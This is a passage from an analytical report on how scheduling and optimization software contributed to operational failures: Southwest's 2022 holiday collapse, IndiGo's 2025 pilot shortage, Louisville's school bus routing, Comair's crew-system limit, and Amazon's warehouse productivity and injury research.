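The statistical reconstruction simulates a day of flights in 15-minute steps. A flight can leave only if its airport has a free plane, and cancellation becomes more likely as planes run out. Planes wait in line to take off and land, and after landing they need time before they can leave again. The main unknowns are the number of planes at each airport at the start of the day, the average delay on the ground (including de-icing), the turnaround time, the flight times, and the ordinary cancellation rate. The method searches for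 values that make the simulated day resemble the real one. If flights keep leaving Las Vegas late on a clear day, for example, and ground delays there seem normal, the best fit may be one in which the airport started the day with too few planes.

The collapse lasted only a few days, so a flexible model could easily overfit. To prevent this, Dawson and colleagues trained one neural network on normal days from earlier in December and on several random samples of the bad days. They penalized the network when the samples led to different answers, then chose the setting that best fit all the bad days together. The method predicted unseen bad days slightly better than the best alternative in a test on the four busiest airports, but the difference was no larger than the variation between runs.

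For the collapse itself, the statistical reconstruction covers December 21 to 24, before the reset. Among the four busiest airports, ground delays rose at Denver, Midway and Dallas, which had severe cold, but not at Las Vegas. Across the ten busiest airports, planes seemed to be in their usual places on the first day, but a shortage grew at Las Vegas, Dallas and Phoenix over the next three days. Nearly half of the planes bound for Las Vegas or Phoenix pass through Denver or Midway, so this is a plausible way for the storm's effects to have reached cities with good weather. It also gives some support to Cantwell's point about the network.

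However, the model doesn't include crews. If a plane was in Las Vegas with nobody to fly it, the missing departure could be attributed only to a lack of planes or to another of the model's unknowns. Some of the inferred shortage of planes may therefore have been a shortage of crews. Watterson told investors in January that aircraft routing had never been an unsolvable problem. This doesn't quite contradict the reconstruction, because the Baker could have found a workable route for every plane even if many started from the wrong city. But the reconstruction stops on December 24, just as the crew problem was becoming the main one, so it is better evidence of how the storm's effects spread than of why Southwest took so long to recover.

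### The $140 million penalty

In December 2023, the U.S. Department of Transportation imposed a $140 million penalty on Southwest, 30 times larger than any earlier consumer protection penalty, according to the department's *DOT Penalizes Southwest Airlines $140 Million for 2022 Holiday Meltdown* (2023). The violations concerned how the airline treated its customers. Hundreds of thousands of passengers couldn't get adequate help by phone, more than a million didn't receive prompt notice of a canceled or delayed flight, and thousands didn't receive prompt refunds.

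Some of the refund problems came from much simpler software than an optimizer. Southwest's refund website accepted a request only if the passenger's name and confirmation number were exactly right. Passengers who typed a zero instead of the letter O got no refund and no error message, and many believed that their requests had gone through. The airline hadn't asked for contact details, so it couldn't easily tell them that their requests had failed. It paid these passengers after the Department's audit found the problem.

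Southwest agreed to the penalty but denied that it had broken the law. The Department had also been investigating whether the airline had scheduled more flights than it could realistically operate, which would count as an unfair and deceptive practice. It closed that investigation as part of the settlement and made no finding. The order therefore doesn't establish whether the software, the schedule or the managers caused the collapse.

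Only $35 million of the penalty was due in cash. The Department credited Southwest with $33 million for frequent-flyer points it had already given to affected passengers. It credited another $72 million for a promise to issue $90 million in vouchers by April 2027 to passengers who arrive at least three hours late through the airline's fault. The penalty was separate from more than $600 million in refunds and reimbursements.

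Two years later, the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Consent Order* (2025) canceled the last cash payment of $11 million, so Southwest paid the Treasury $24 million in total. The Department instead credited the airline for spending $112.4 million on its operations center, including on optimizers for aircraft and crew recovery. The Department noted that in 2022 Southwest ranked sixth among the ten largest US airlines for punctuality and eighth for the share of flights completed. In the first nine months of 2025 it ranked third on both measures, which the Department attributed to the investments.

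These rankings are weak evidence of whether Southwest could now handle a similar storm. The 2022 figures include the collapse, so an improvement was likely whatever the airline spent. Southwest also ranked third for punctuality in January 2023, before it could have made most of the investments. And shortly before the collapse, it was completing 99.1% of its flights, its best rate in several years. Its results are also worse in more recent figures. TripStow, a travel app that uses official data, ranks Southwest seventh of 12 US airlines for punctuality between September 2025 and August 2026, with 0.9% of flights canceled, about the same as just before the collapse.

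### What Southwest has repaired

Watterson told the Senate committee on February 9, 2023 that the fix to SkySolver would go live the next day, only six weeks after the airline had resumed its full schedule. By March, Southwest Airlines (2023) had announced that the upgrade was in place. It is meant to help schedulers work through a large backlog of broken crew schedules with less manual work.

Other changes were meant to prevent such a backlog or clear it sooner. Southwest trained employees from elsewhere in the company to help the schedulers in an emergency. It set clearer criteria for stepping up its response as conditions worsened, and put the people who design the schedule under the same senior leader as the people who run it each day. It expanded the electronic tools crews use to contact schedulers. For winter weather, it bought de-icing trucks, 200 engine covers and 16 heaters for ground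 equipment, and began securing more space for de-icing in Denver, Chicago, Dallas and Nashville.

Combining aircraft and crew recovery is harder. In January 2023, Watterson said the airline would create a team in the operations center to bring crew data into cancellation decisions. In its March plan, the airline promised to integrate the two better, and the 2025 order mentions optimizers for both. That could mean one program that plans for aircraft and crews together, or two improved programs that still work separately.

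### How much the solver contributed

The reset gives a rough estimate of how many cancellations resulted from the failure to match crews and planes. Southwest cut its schedule from 4,000 daily flights to 1,500 for three days, mainly to get crews and planes back into position. That amounts to about 7,500 cancellations, nearly half of the total. Some of the cancellations between December 24 and 26 had the same cause, so the matching failure probably led to more cancellations than the weather did.

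A version of SkySolver that could repair old assignments might have prevented many of these cancellations. To that extent, the collapse is a clear case of a brittle optimizer. But it doesn't closely resemble the five-leg example, in which a plan fails because the solver left out slack to save money. Southwest had plenty of pilots, and Watterson testified that it had more employees per aircraft than ever before. It ran short of schedulers, phone capacity, de-icing equipment and accurate information. The Baker is closer to the problem of an incomplete objective, because it improved routes for planes and passengers without accounting for crews.

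Managers still seem more responsible than the software. They decided how much winter equipment to buy and how many schedulers to have ready. According to Murray, they also called on reserve pilots before overtime volunteers to save money, and changed course too late. The 2021 breakdown had given them a reason to test what would happen if thousands of crew changes arrived at once. Such a test would probably have exposed the gap in SkySolver.

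The speed of the repair complicates the union's argument about underinvestment. GE and Southwest fixed the flaw within weeks, so neither money nor technical difficulty seems to have been the main obstacle, and nobody had asked for the repair. The flaw may have been easy to miss, since GE's other customers hadn't reported it either. Southwest's lack of an adequate way to manage its crews once the program could no longer do so is harder to excuse. Schedulers resorted to pencil and paper, as Watterson told employees on December 26, and they couldn't keep up.

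## Other planning failures: IndiGo, Louisville's school buses and Comair

Southwest had enough pilots but lost track of them. IndiGo, India's largest airline, ran short of pilots who could legally fly, despite knowing for more than a year that the rules on their working hours would change. In Louisville, Kentucky, a software company drew up school bus routes that drivers couldn't complete on time. At Comair, a US regional airline, the crew software stopped working after a fixed number of changes.

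### IndiGo and the new rest rules

India's aviation regulator, the Directorate General of Civil Aviation, tightened its limits on pilots' duty hours to reduce fatigue. Pilots had to get more rest each week and could fly fewer hours at night. The regulator published the rules in early 2024 and gave airlines 12 to 18 months to comply, according to The Wire (2026). The first phase took effect on July 1, 2025, and the second on November 1. In *Statement Regarding Operational Disruption in the services of Indigo*, the aviation minister, Naidu (2025), told parliament that IndiGo had promised to comply fully and had confirmed that it was ready for its winter schedule.

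Between December 3 and 5, IndiGo canceled 2,507 flights and delayed 1,852, which stranded more than 300,000 passengers, according to News On AIR's *DGCA imposes over Rs 22 crore fine on IndiGo Airlines* (2026). The airline flew only 706 flights on December 5, but was flying more than 1,800 a day again by the time Naidu spoke. Business Standard reports more than 4,200 cancellations over a longer period, December 1 to 9, and *One airline, nationwide disruption* (Dinakaran, 2026) reports nearly a million stranded passengers.

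A rest rule can do this much damage because an optimizer that minimizes crew cost tends to produce schedules with little slack. As an invented example, suppose an airline has 1,000 pilots who may each work 80 hours a month, and its schedule uses 77,000 of those 80,000 hours. If new rules cut the usable hours by 8%, to 73,600, the airline is 3,400 hours short. An airline whose schedule used 72,000 hours could adopt the same rules without canceling any flights.

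In this example the shortage is only about 4% of the schedule, but IndiGo lost well over half its flights on the worst day. The remaining cancellations probably came from knock-on effects, as at Southwest. Replacement crews with few spare hours may soon have reached their own duty limits. The regulator's inquiry also described cascading cancellations, according to ThePrint's *IndiGo fined Rs 22 cr by DGCA over December flight disruption chaos* (2026).

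### What the regulator blamed

The inquiry named four main causes: "over-optimisation of operations", "inadequate regulatory preparedness", "deficiencies in system software support", and shortcomings in "management structure and operational control", according to Infrastructure Today's *DGCA Fines IndiGo ₹222 Million, Warns Management Over December Flight Disruptions*.

The first of these refers to a priority set by managers rather than to a fault in software. According to News On AIR's summary, an overriding focus on getting the most out of crews, aircraft and the network reduced the buffers in the rosters.

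The software finding is harder to interpret. ThePrint reports that IndiGo's planning and crew scheduling systems didn't sufficiently account for the new rules. The programs may still have contained the old duty limits, so that illegal rosters looked acceptable. Or they may have contained the right limits, and managers sold more flights than the pilots could cover. In that case the solver would have shown uncovered flights weeks ahead, and the fault would lie almost entirely with management. The public record doesn't settle which happened, because the regulator's full report is confidential and News On AIR's list of causes leaves out software.

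IndiGo's chairman blamed an "unexpected chain of events", according to Onmanorama's *IndiGo orders full review of flight disruptions; chairman issues apology* (2025). This explanation seems incomplete, because the airline knew the dates of the rule change in advance and Naidu told parliament that all other airlines continued to operate smoothly. But the government had its own reasons to blame the airline. The government's regulator had overseen the transition, and the ministry later ordered an inquiry into the regulator.

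In January 2026, the regulator fined IndiGo 222 million rupees, or roughly $2.5 million. This included 18 million for breaches of aviation requirements and 3 million for each of the 68 days the airline failed to comply with the duty rules. The regulator also cautioned the chief executive, warned five other managers, and ordered the airline to relieve the head of its operations control center of operational duties. IndiGo had to provide a bank guarantee of 500 million rupees, which the regulator will release in stages as it verifies improvements in governance, staffing, fatigue management and board oversight, as well as in digital systems.

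The chief executive, Pieter Elbers, has since left, and IndiGo has appointed Willie Walsh, a former head of the airlines' global trade body, according to The Week's *20 years of IndiGo* (2026). Gokulan reported in *IndiGo hires aviation veteran for independent review after disruption* that the board also hired outside aviation experts to find the root causes.

India's competition authority is investigating whether IndiGo, which has about 66% of the domestic market, abused its dominance during the disruption. To settle the case, the airline has offered to convene a crisis group online within 15 minutes of a large disruption and in person within an hour, according to Prokerala's *CCI seeks public comments on IndiGo offer* (2026). Prokerala's *CCI notifies new rules for commitment applications in antitrust cases* (2026) reports that in mid-August the authority had finished its public consultation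 but had not yet decided.

Another way to restore slack is to loosen the rules. In July 2026, IndiGo's managing director, Rahul Bhatia, asked for a review of the duty limits, arguing that they raise costs and make Indian airlines less competitive (Free Press Journal's *IndiGo MD Rahul Bhatia Calls For Review Of Pilot Duty Rules*). Pilots' groups oppose any weakening. Looser rules would make the same rosters legal again, but pilots would be more tired and passengers would face a higher risk of accidents.

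### Louisville's plan to save drivers

Jefferson County Public Schools, the district that serves Louisville, didn't have enough bus drivers. It ended the 2022–23 school year with 731 bus routes, and its staff expected to have about 550 drivers in August 2023. The district had also approved a plan that gave more children a choice between a nearby school and a distant one, which it estimated would add 100 to 125 routes. These figures come from Prismatic Services' *An Assessment of the Transportation Program and the Transportation Activities*, an audit the district commissioned after the bus service failed.

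The district hired AlphaRoute, a company that grew out of research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to close the gap. Its main method was to stagger school start times. A bus can usually make only one run if every school opens at the same time, but one bus and driver can make three if schools open at 7:40, 8:40 and 9:40. AlphaRoute's plan needed only 567 buses, partly because it also gave most buses different runs in the morning and the afternoon and sent some buses to several schools with the same start time.

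When a bus makes three runs, a late first run makes the second and third late too. Drivers had previously made two runs on most mornings. By January 2024, 382 of the 554 morning buses had at least three runs, as did 548 of the 564 afternoon buses.

The district had told AlphaRoute that its main objective was greater efficiency to improve students' experience, with later starts for older students, less crowded buses and shorter rides. In its notes, AlphaRoute reduced this to cutting the number of buses and changing some schools' start times. The auditors object that this ignored crowding and long rides, which seems only half right. AlphaRoute set stricter limits on crowding for older students than the district had asked for, but it allowed rides of 70 minutes, or 90 for students at magnet schools (which draw from the whole district), when the district's old target had been 60.

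### Thirty seconds a stop

AlphaRoute also asked the district how much time to allow for each part of a run. The auditors compared the district's answers with the settings AlphaRoute then wrote down.

| Time allowance | District's answer | AlphaRoute's setting |
|---|---|---|
| Each stop, whatever the number of students | "60?" seconds | 30 seconds |
| Each student getting on or off | "10?" seconds | 5 seconds |
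| Arrival before the opening bell | "15-20?" minutes | 5 minutes |
| Wait at a school before the next run | "probably 5-10 minutes" | 5 minutes |

The district wrote the question marks, which the auditors take to mean that its representative didn't know the real figures. So AlphaRoute replaced guesses with more optimistic numbers, and neither side seems to have timed any buses.

AlphaRoute's plan had 33,363 stops across the morning and afternoon, or about 29 per bus each morning. If each stop took 60 seconds instead of the planned 30, the average bus would fall about 15 minutes behind over the morning, even with clear roads. An error in the opposite direction was that the plan allowed for all of the roughly 63,000 students eligible to ride, while state data suggest that only about 50,000 did. Some stops would have had nobody waiting.

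The GPS records from August 9, the first day of school, show delays growing through the morning. Among recorded arrivals, 45% were late at schools that opened at 7:40, 74% at those that opened at 8:40, and 82% at those that opened at 9:40. Some arrivals may have been wrongly recorded as late because the district hadn't set up the GPS zones properly, but probably not enough to remove the trend.

Delays that carry over from one run to the next would produce this trend, whatever caused them. Optimistic time settings could have caused the delays, and so could unfamiliar routes. Drivers received route sheets of 30 pages or more, compared with about 12 in earlier years, and the sheets lacked directions from the bus depot to the first stop. Some included instructions to turn around in the middle of a street.

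In the afternoon, delays could build up over even more runs. About 16% of recorded bus arrivals at schools came more than 45 minutes after dismissal, and those buses still had to take the children home. Loller, O'Brien and Schreiner (2023) reported in *The tech company touting its MIT connection that stranded Kentucky school kids* that some children didn't get home until nearly 10 p.m. The district then closed its schools, and students missed more than a week of classes.

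### The dispute over 5,000 stops

AlphaRoute offered a different explanation, saying that district staff added about 5,000 stops, an increase of 15%, after it delivered its routes, and that on some routes they didn't add the time to serve them. The superintendent, Marty Pollio, initially agreed. He told reporters that the old schedule had some "room for error" and the new one had none, and he declined to blame the company.

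The auditors replied that staff had to add stops because AlphaRoute's routes were incomplete. They found that the routes mostly left out two schools, many daycare stops, and about 1,500 students who had kept their places at their old schools. AlphaRoute's chief executive, John Hanlon, told Louisville Public Media that the finding about the two schools was "100% untrue", and that fewer than 100 students lacked a morning or afternoon stop.

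The auditors' estimates for six kinds of missing or faulty stops add up to 5,018, almost exactly the number that staff added. This match is less convincing than it looks because about 3,000 of those stops come from assuming that each of the 1,500 students at their old schools needed a new stop in the morning and another in the afternoon. Many could have shared a stop or used an existing one. The auditors also say that neither AlphaRoute nor the district could explain exactly why staff had added the stops.

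The extra stops were probably only part of the problem. They averaged four or five per bus each morning. If each stop took a minute and its detour took another, the average bus would lose about nine minutes, which is less than the possible loss from the 30-second setting. Some buses would have lost much more, because staff didn't spread the stops evenly.

The two sides also disagree about who caused the delay in finishing the routes. The district normally completes its routes by early July and had expected AlphaRoute's in March and May. According to the auditors, the district received the final version on July 17, about three weeks before school started. Hanlon says that AlphaRoute delivered a complete plan in May, but that the district asked for another and didn't send the data for it until mid-June. Emails obtained by Louisville Public Media show that the district sent data for a "final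 scenario" on June 13 and that the finished plan was ready on July 7. This supports Hanlon on the cause of the delay, but by either account, drivers and schedulers had too little time to test the routes.

### What the district knew beforehand

Several days before the first day of school, managers had a list of more than 70 schools where they expected buses to be 20 to 30 minutes late. When staff at one school pointed out that some buses weren't due until more than an hour after dismissal, the central office told them, in effect, to wait and see what happened on the first day. The district didn't add any staff to its bus phone line.

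The district had also kept its own transportation department out of the planning. The department's director asked to join and was refused, although the staff had more than 100 years of combined experience with school buses. Louisville Public Media's *Audit reveals JCPS botched transportation rollout the result of sprawling central office* stresses that the district also didn't check AlphaRoute's references. Columbus, Ohio, had begun using AlphaRoute's routes in 2022 and went back to its old software partway through the year because it couldn't make changes quickly enough. Cincinnati had to redo its routes and check each stop in person.

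AlphaRoute should have known the theory, because one of its founders, Dimitris Bertsimas, helped develop it. "The Price of Robustness," his paper with Melvyn Sim, showed how to protect a plan against uncertain numbers. A plan that assumes 30 seconds for every stop and leaves five minutes before the bell has very little of this protection.

Hanlon argues that the auditors can't be impartial because Prismatic Services competes with AlphaRoute. Prismatic's founder, Tatia Prieto, answers that the firm sells neither algorithms nor routing software. But it does advise districts on routes and start times, and after Prieto's presentation several school board members wanted to hire it for help with the next year's routes. Prismatic's interest in such work is a reason to trust the audit more on the settings and GPS records than on who was to blame for the missing stops. The auditors' evidence also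 had gaps, because few staff had kept notes of meetings, some feared retaliation for talking, and the auditors found fewer emails than they expected.

### Comair's hard limit

In December 2004, Comair, a subsidiary of Delta, had to reassign many crews after a winter storm hit its base near Cincinnati. According to press reports at the time, its crew scheduling program could handle only about 32,000 changes a month. Comair reached the limit on the night of December 24, the program stopped working, and the airline canceled all its roughly 1,100 flights on Christmas Day.

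The reported figure suggests that the software stored the count of changes as a signed 16-bit integer, as programs of that era often did. Such an integer can't go above 32,767. In an ordinary month the airline made far fewer changes, so the limit did no harm and was easy to overlook.

This was an ordinary software failure, unrelated to how the program chose among plans. A payroll or hotel booking system could fail in the same way.

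### Three failures, three repairs

A better solver wouldn't have prevented any of these failures, and might have made two of them worse. At IndiGo, a solver that found cheaper rosters would have removed more slack. In Louisville, it would have found a plan that used fewer buses and depended more on the 30-second stop. At Comair, a better solver would have made no difference once the program had stopped.

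The repairs differ much more in the money and work they required. IndiGo needed more pilots or fewer flights, and either would have cost it money every month. Louisville could have learned a lot by timing a sample of stops and having drivers try out the routes, though realistic times would probably have shown that 567 buses weren't enough. Comair needed a larger counter, which is a small repair for a programmer who knows about the problem. The gap in Southwest's crew software was closer to Comair's problem, since the vendor fixed it within weeks of being asked.

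The software limit at Comair was the cheapest of the three faults to repair and the one managers were least likely to notice. IndiGo's managers knew when the rules would change, and Louisville's had a list of the schools where buses would be late. Both of those failures involved software but depended on decisions to go ahead. Comair's managers may not have known that the limit existed, although they could have asked how the program would cope with an unusually bad month.

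### What inquiries can't show

Inquiries begin after something has gone wrong, so they rarely examine organizations that used similar software without trouble. Suppose 100 airlines use crew optimizers, five of them collapse, and inquiries into those five find that all had thin buffers. The inquiries can't show whether thin buffers set these five apart, because they don't cover the other 95. If 20 of the 100 airlines had thin buffers, a quarter of those airlines collapsed, and thin buffers look dangerous. If all 100 had them, thin buffers can't explain why these five collapsed and the other 95 didn't.

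Other Indian airlines came through the same rule change, so the rules alone can't explain IndiGo's collapse. But the comparison doesn't show whether the others had better software, more pilots or less ambitious schedules. Boston is the nearest thing to a success for the research behind AlphaRoute. News reports said the researchers helped the city cut 50 buses and save $5 million, after officials had checked and adjusted the routes. That suggests human review made a difference, but the district says it only ever used the routing software in a limited way.

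Investigators can also list causes without showing how much each one mattered. India's regulator named four causes but published no estimate of how many flights would have run if any one of them had been absent. Louisville introduced new school choices, new start times and new routes on the same day, and the auditors compare the three to the strands of a braided rug. They can show that a setting was unrealistic, but they can't determine how August 9 would have gone with 60-second stops and the old start times.

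We also can't tell from the reports of trouble in Columbus and Cincinnati how often AlphaRoute's plans fail. Loller and colleagues published them a week after the Louisville buses ran late, when a district's bad experience was more newsworthy than an uneventful school year.

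## Warehouse work: injury records and company documents

US employers report injuries for individual warehouses, so researchers can compare one company's sites with other companies' sites. They couldn't make that comparison from the inquiries into IndiGo and Louisville. Most of the evidence concerns Amazon, which employs more than 740,000 people in over 1,000 US warehouses and times their work closely.

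The fullest account is *The "Injury-Productivity Trade-off"* (2024), which Democratic staff on the Senate's health, education, labor and pensions (HELP) committee wrote after investigating Amazon for 18 months. The staff interviewed 135 workers and received 285 documents from the company. The workers volunteered, so they aren't a random sample, and the committee's chairman, Bernie Sanders, was already a critic of Amazon. The company's internal documents are stronger evidence than the interviews, although the staff saw only some of them.

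### Who sets the pace

In Amazon's robotic warehouses, robots bring tall containers of goods to workers standing at stations. A picker takes an item out of the container and puts it in a bin, and a stower does the reverse. Software assigns the tasks, and the next container often arrives right behind the last.

Amazon's measures of this work include *rate* (items handled per hour), *takt time* (seconds between scans) and *unknown idle time* (time away from the task without an accepted reason). Workers told the committee that managers expected up to 450 items an hour in picking and 350 in stowing. The highest rate was 600 an hour for workers who seal small items in envelopes, which is one every six seconds, or 5,400 over a ten-hour shift with an hour of breaks.

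Amazon's software counts the items each worker handles, times the gaps between them and ranks the worker against others doing the same job at the same site. It can also start the disciplinary process automatically by flagging the slowest 5%. People at Amazon chose that percentage and have changed it more than once. Managers also decide which pauses to excuse. In December 2023, the software recorded 48 minutes of idle time for one worker who had made several trips to the restroom. The manager excused 14 minutes and gave the worker a written warning for the other 34.

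Amazon denies having fixed quotas. It says its expectations reflect what the team at each site is achieving that week, adjusted for factors such as the season, and that most people meet them. But a target that rises with the team's output can still push people to speed up. Suppose 100 pickers average 250 items an hour and the software flags the slowest five. If everyone works 20% faster, the software still flags five people, and a target based on the team's output rises to 300. In October 2020 the rule was softer, because the system sent write-ups only to flagged workers whose rate was also below half the expected rate. Amazon says it rarely fires anyone for slow work.

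Most of this software measures people, unlike an airline's crew-scheduling optimizer, which searches for the best plan. In warehouses, managers do much of the searching when they raise targets or coach the slowest workers, and so do workers when they look for shortcuts to keep up.

### The choice of comparison group

In 2023, Amazon's warehouses recorded 6.54 injuries per 100 full-time workers, counting only those that needed more than first aid. This was over 30% above the US warehouse average of 4.8. Amazon is big enough to raise that average, so the Senate HELP Committee staff also compared it with warehouses run by other companies. Amazon's rate was nearly double theirs in every year from 2017 to 2023. Its worst site, in Spokane, Washington, recorded 27 injuries per 100 workers in 2023.

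Amazon prefers a comparison with warehouses that have at least 1,000 employees, because the buildings it includes average 1,400. The gap is much smaller in this comparison, and in 2022 it almost disappeared.

| Year | Amazon warehouses (injuries per 100 workers) | All US warehouses with 1,000 or more employees |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9.01 | 5.8 |
| 2020 | 6.59 | 5.5 |
| 2021 | 7.64 | 6.7 |
| 2022 | 6.97 | 6.8 |
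| 2023 | 6.54 | 5.4 |

The committee staff object that only 168 of Amazon's 419 warehouses in the 2023 data had 1,000 employees. Those 168 sites also employed nearly 80% of everyone who worked in a US warehouse of that size, so Amazon is largely comparing itself with itself. This seems right, but the figures don't fit together well. If Amazon's large sites had the company's overall rate of 6.54, the other large warehouses would need a rate below 1 to bring the average down to 5.4. Either Amazon's largest sites are safer than its smaller ones, or the two sources don't match. (Amazon's rates come from its own reports to the safety regulator, and the averages come from a government survey.)

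The committee's comparison leaves out the smaller Amazon buildings that count as courier and express delivery. Their injury rate in 2023 was 6.3, compared with 9.7 for that industry.

Amazon and the committee staff also disagree about the trend. Amazon says its injury rate fell by 28% from 2019 to 2023, and that the rate of injuries serious enough to keep people off work fell by 75%. The committee staff reply that 2019 was an unusually bad year, with a rate 24% above 2017's. From 2017 to 2023, the rate fell by only about 10%. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Private industry nonfatal workplace injuries and illness down in 2025* reports a third consecutive annual decline nationwide, so a further fall at Amazon in those years would be weak evidence that its own policies had worked.

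Amazon's main argument that speed doesn't cause injuries is that injuries fell as its deliveries got faster. But Amazon attributes the faster deliveries to moving products closer to customers and removing steps from the journey. A parcel can arrive sooner without anyone picking faster, so the trend doesn't show whether a higher picking rate hurts people.

### Project Soteria

In the early months of the COVID-19 pandemic, injury rates at Amazon's warehouses fell 40% below their 2019 level. The company started Project Soteria to find out why. According to the Senate HELP Committee, the team analyzed more than 4 million data points on about 423,000 employees over 28 weeks. It looked at 42 variables, including the weight people lifted, customer demand and disciplinary write-ups.

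Amazon had paused discipline for slow work that March and offered unlimited unpaid time off until May. The Soteria team concluded that both changes had reduced injuries. At some sites, a worker's risk of injury doubled after a first write-up for slowness, which the team attributed to stress and fear of losing the job. Every 15 extra hours of flexible time off lowered the chance of a reported injury by 15%. The team asked to keep discipline paused while it continued its research, and apparently also asked to test more generous time off at some sites.

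Senior leaders refused, and the team wrote in an August 2020 report that leaders wanted ways to reduce injuries "without negatively impacting rate/productivity" or on-time delivery. The team then studied what it called the "injury-productivity trade-off", looking for the highest picking rate that would keep the likelihood of injury below a set level. It estimated that the rate could rise from 282 to 341 items an hour, but only with seven other changes, such as full staffing and over 600% more unpaid time off. The increase would also have required many more write-ups, which the same report linked to injuries. The committee found no evidence that Amazon adopted the plan.

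In optimization terms, output was the objective and the injury rate was a constraint. The team had estimated the connection between injuries and speed, and leaders had asked for solutions that didn't reduce output.

Amazon temporarily adopted one proposal. When it resumed disciplining workers for slow work in October 2020, it flagged the slowest 3% instead of 5%, but it later returned to 5%. The Soteria team also tried rotating pickers into other jobs for at least a quarter of each shift at a warehouse in Washington State. Strains and similar injuries (musculoskeletal disorders) fell by half. The average picking rate dropped from 300 to 260 at first, but by the end of the trial it was higher than at the start. A three-month trial at one site is weak evidence, but it suggests that some protections reduce output very little. Amazon says it has introduced job rotation at some sites, though it's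 unclear whether the trial led to this.

### The rebuttal by Amazon's economists

In 2022 the Soteria team proposed a pause of 10 to 15 seconds before each new container reached a worker. Amazon asked Core AI, another internal group made up of economists, engineers and scientists, to check the team's analysis. Core AI came to the opposite conclusion, finding that workers who averaged 250 items an hour had close to half the injury rate of those who averaged 100. It suggested that some workers were both slower and more prone to injury, a trait it called "frailty".

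The committee treats this idea as an insult to workers, but differences between workers are a problem for any study of this kind and could explain one of Soteria's main findings. Write-ups go to the slowest workers, so if slow workers are more likely to get hurt for some other reason, people with write-ups will have more injuries even if discipline does no harm. The pandemic also changed a lot at once, which makes it hard to credit two policies with the fall in injuries in 2020. Austin Nichols, a member of Core AI, testified in a Washington State case that the Soteria team had failed to account for such confounding factors.

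Core AI's result has a similar weakness, because an injury can slow a worker down. One worker told the committee that an injury had reduced his rate from 212 picks an hour to 55. Core AI couldn't follow individuals over time, and it acknowledged that some people may report injuries after they have slowed down. It also had data on workers' speeds but not their targets. A demanding target could injure people who struggle to meet it, even if the fastest workers are the safest.

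A third internal team compared productivity and injuries from 2017 to 2022. It found a strong correlation at the robotic sites that handle small items, but a weak one or none at several other kinds of site. An Amazon witness criticized this analysis, too, for ignoring confounders.

A trial of the longer pauses would have provided better evidence than any of these studies, especially if Amazon had chosen the sites at random. Core AI recommended against the trial, and Amazon didn't run it.

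Amazon says that it never used the Soteria paper and that its economists found the work "flawed and inaccurate". The economists' criticism is a good reason to distrust Soteria's estimates, but it doesn't explain why leaders turned down the first proposals in 2020. They cited productivity at the time, about two years before Core AI reviewed the work.

### Project Elderwand and the limit of 1,940

Around 2021, another Amazon team, Project Elderwand, studied how picking at robotic sites affects the lower back. It estimated that the strain becomes excessive between 1,690 and 1,940 picks in a ten-hour shift. The team proposed the top of that range as a limit, or about 216 picks an hour excluding breaks. The average picker was making 2,398 picks per shift, and at some sites the number could exceed 3,000.

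The team estimated that the limit would reduce the risk of musculoskeletal disorders by 19.1%. Picks would fall by the same percentage if the average dropped from 2,398 to 1,940, so the team may have assumed that risk is proportional to repetitions. It also reported that each additional 100 items raises the risk of injury by 0.7% to 0.9%. At that rate, removing 458 picks would reduce the risk by only about 3% to 4%. The benefit of the limit is therefore quite uncertain, and 1,940 isn't a sharp line between safe and dangerous work.

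The team wanted to enforce the limit by adapting software that already suggested 30-second breaks. If someone worked too fast, the computer would stop assigning tasks until the person had rested. Amazon approved a small preliminary trial. The team had planned to judge it by its effect on operations, workers and customers, because the sample was too small to show whether injuries fell.

Amazon told the Senate staff that the trial had shown the breaks to be ineffective, and ABC News' *Senate report alleges Amazon rejected warehouse safety recommendations due to productivity concerns* reports the same defense. But the Senate HELP Committee points out that a company witness in the Washington case attributed the result to the program's technical inability to hold workers to the limit on repetitions. Because the trial never enforced the limit, it couldn't show whether doing so would prevent back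 injuries. Amazon could also have limited repetitions more simply by lowering its expected rates.

### The Washington State ruling

The Washington State Department of Labor & Industries cited Amazon four times in 2021 and 2022 for unsafe conditions. In *Amazon cited for unsafe work practices at Kent fulfillment center*, the department classed the Kent violation as willful because it had already cited the company for similar hazards elsewhere. It suggested remedies such as adjustable platforms, powered equipment and a safe pace for each process.

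Amazon appealed, and in July 2024, after hearings that stretched over a year, Judge Stephen Pfeifer ruled that the state lacked enough evidence that the pace of work was hazardous, as Insurance Journal (2024) reported. According to Amazon, the judge heard six weeks of testimony from employees, ergonomists and other experts, some of it about Soteria's flaws. The state's appeals board upheld the decision that October. The department then planned to go to superior court, where a judge can try the case again on the same record, according to Bend Bulletin's *Amazon scores another victory in WA warehouse safety trial* (2024).

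The Senate staff gave this ruling little more than a footnote. It deserves more weight because each side could present experts and challenge the other's, a procedure the Senate inquiry lacked. But the state had the burden of proof, so the judge could find its evidence of a hazard insufficient without finding that the pace was safe. The case also covered only some of Amazon's sites in Washington.

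The federal safety regulator had suggested fewer repetitions and more breaks at several Amazon warehouses, but it later withdrew all but one of its ergonomic citations in a settlement with the company. Amazon says the settlement includes no claim of wrongdoing for the withdrawn citations and doesn't order new safety controls. This is weaker support for Amazon than the Washington ruling, because settlements usually reflect the cost and risk of a trial as well as the evidence.

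### Robots and the kind of injury

Researchers Gordon Burtch, Brad Greenwood and Kiron Ravindran compared injuries at Amazon's robotic and traditional warehouses between 2016 and 2020. They counted an injury as severe if it kept the person off work. Minor injuries, such as sprains and repetitive strain, often led to lighter duties instead. The robotic sites had 40% fewer severe injuries but 77% more minor ones, according to George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn't made workers safer*. The increase in minor injuries was sharpest at busy times such as Amazon's Prime Day sale and the winter holidays.

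Whether robots increase the total depends on the mix of injuries. If a traditional site has 50 severe injuries and 50 minor ones, a robotic site would have about 30 severe and 89 minor at these percentages, for a total of 119. If the traditional site has 70 severe and 30 minor, the total falls to about 95. The two effects cancel when severe injuries are nearly twice as common as minor ones. A worker may prefer the robotic site even if the total rises, since a sprain is usually less serious than an injury from falling off a ladder.

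The researchers also read thousands of online posts by Amazon workers. People at robotic sites described less exhausting work but much higher targets, in some cases two to three times the picking rate of traditional sites. Some reported burnout from the repetition. This fits the view that pace causes strain injuries, but workers at robotic sites also walk less, lift less and repeat the same movements more often, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of pace. Busy periods can't isolate it either, because they can bring longer shifts and new staff as well as pressure to speed up. Researchers would need to compare sites with the same equipment but different targets to isolate the effect of quotas, and sites with the same targets but different ways of assigning or timing the work to isolate the effect of the software.

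Lost-time injuries at Amazon fell by 75%, much more than the 28% fall in all recordable injuries. Robots may have made the typical injury less serious, but an employer can also lower the lost-time rate by giving injured people lighter work instead of time off, even if just as many people get hurt.

### Regulating scanners and quotas

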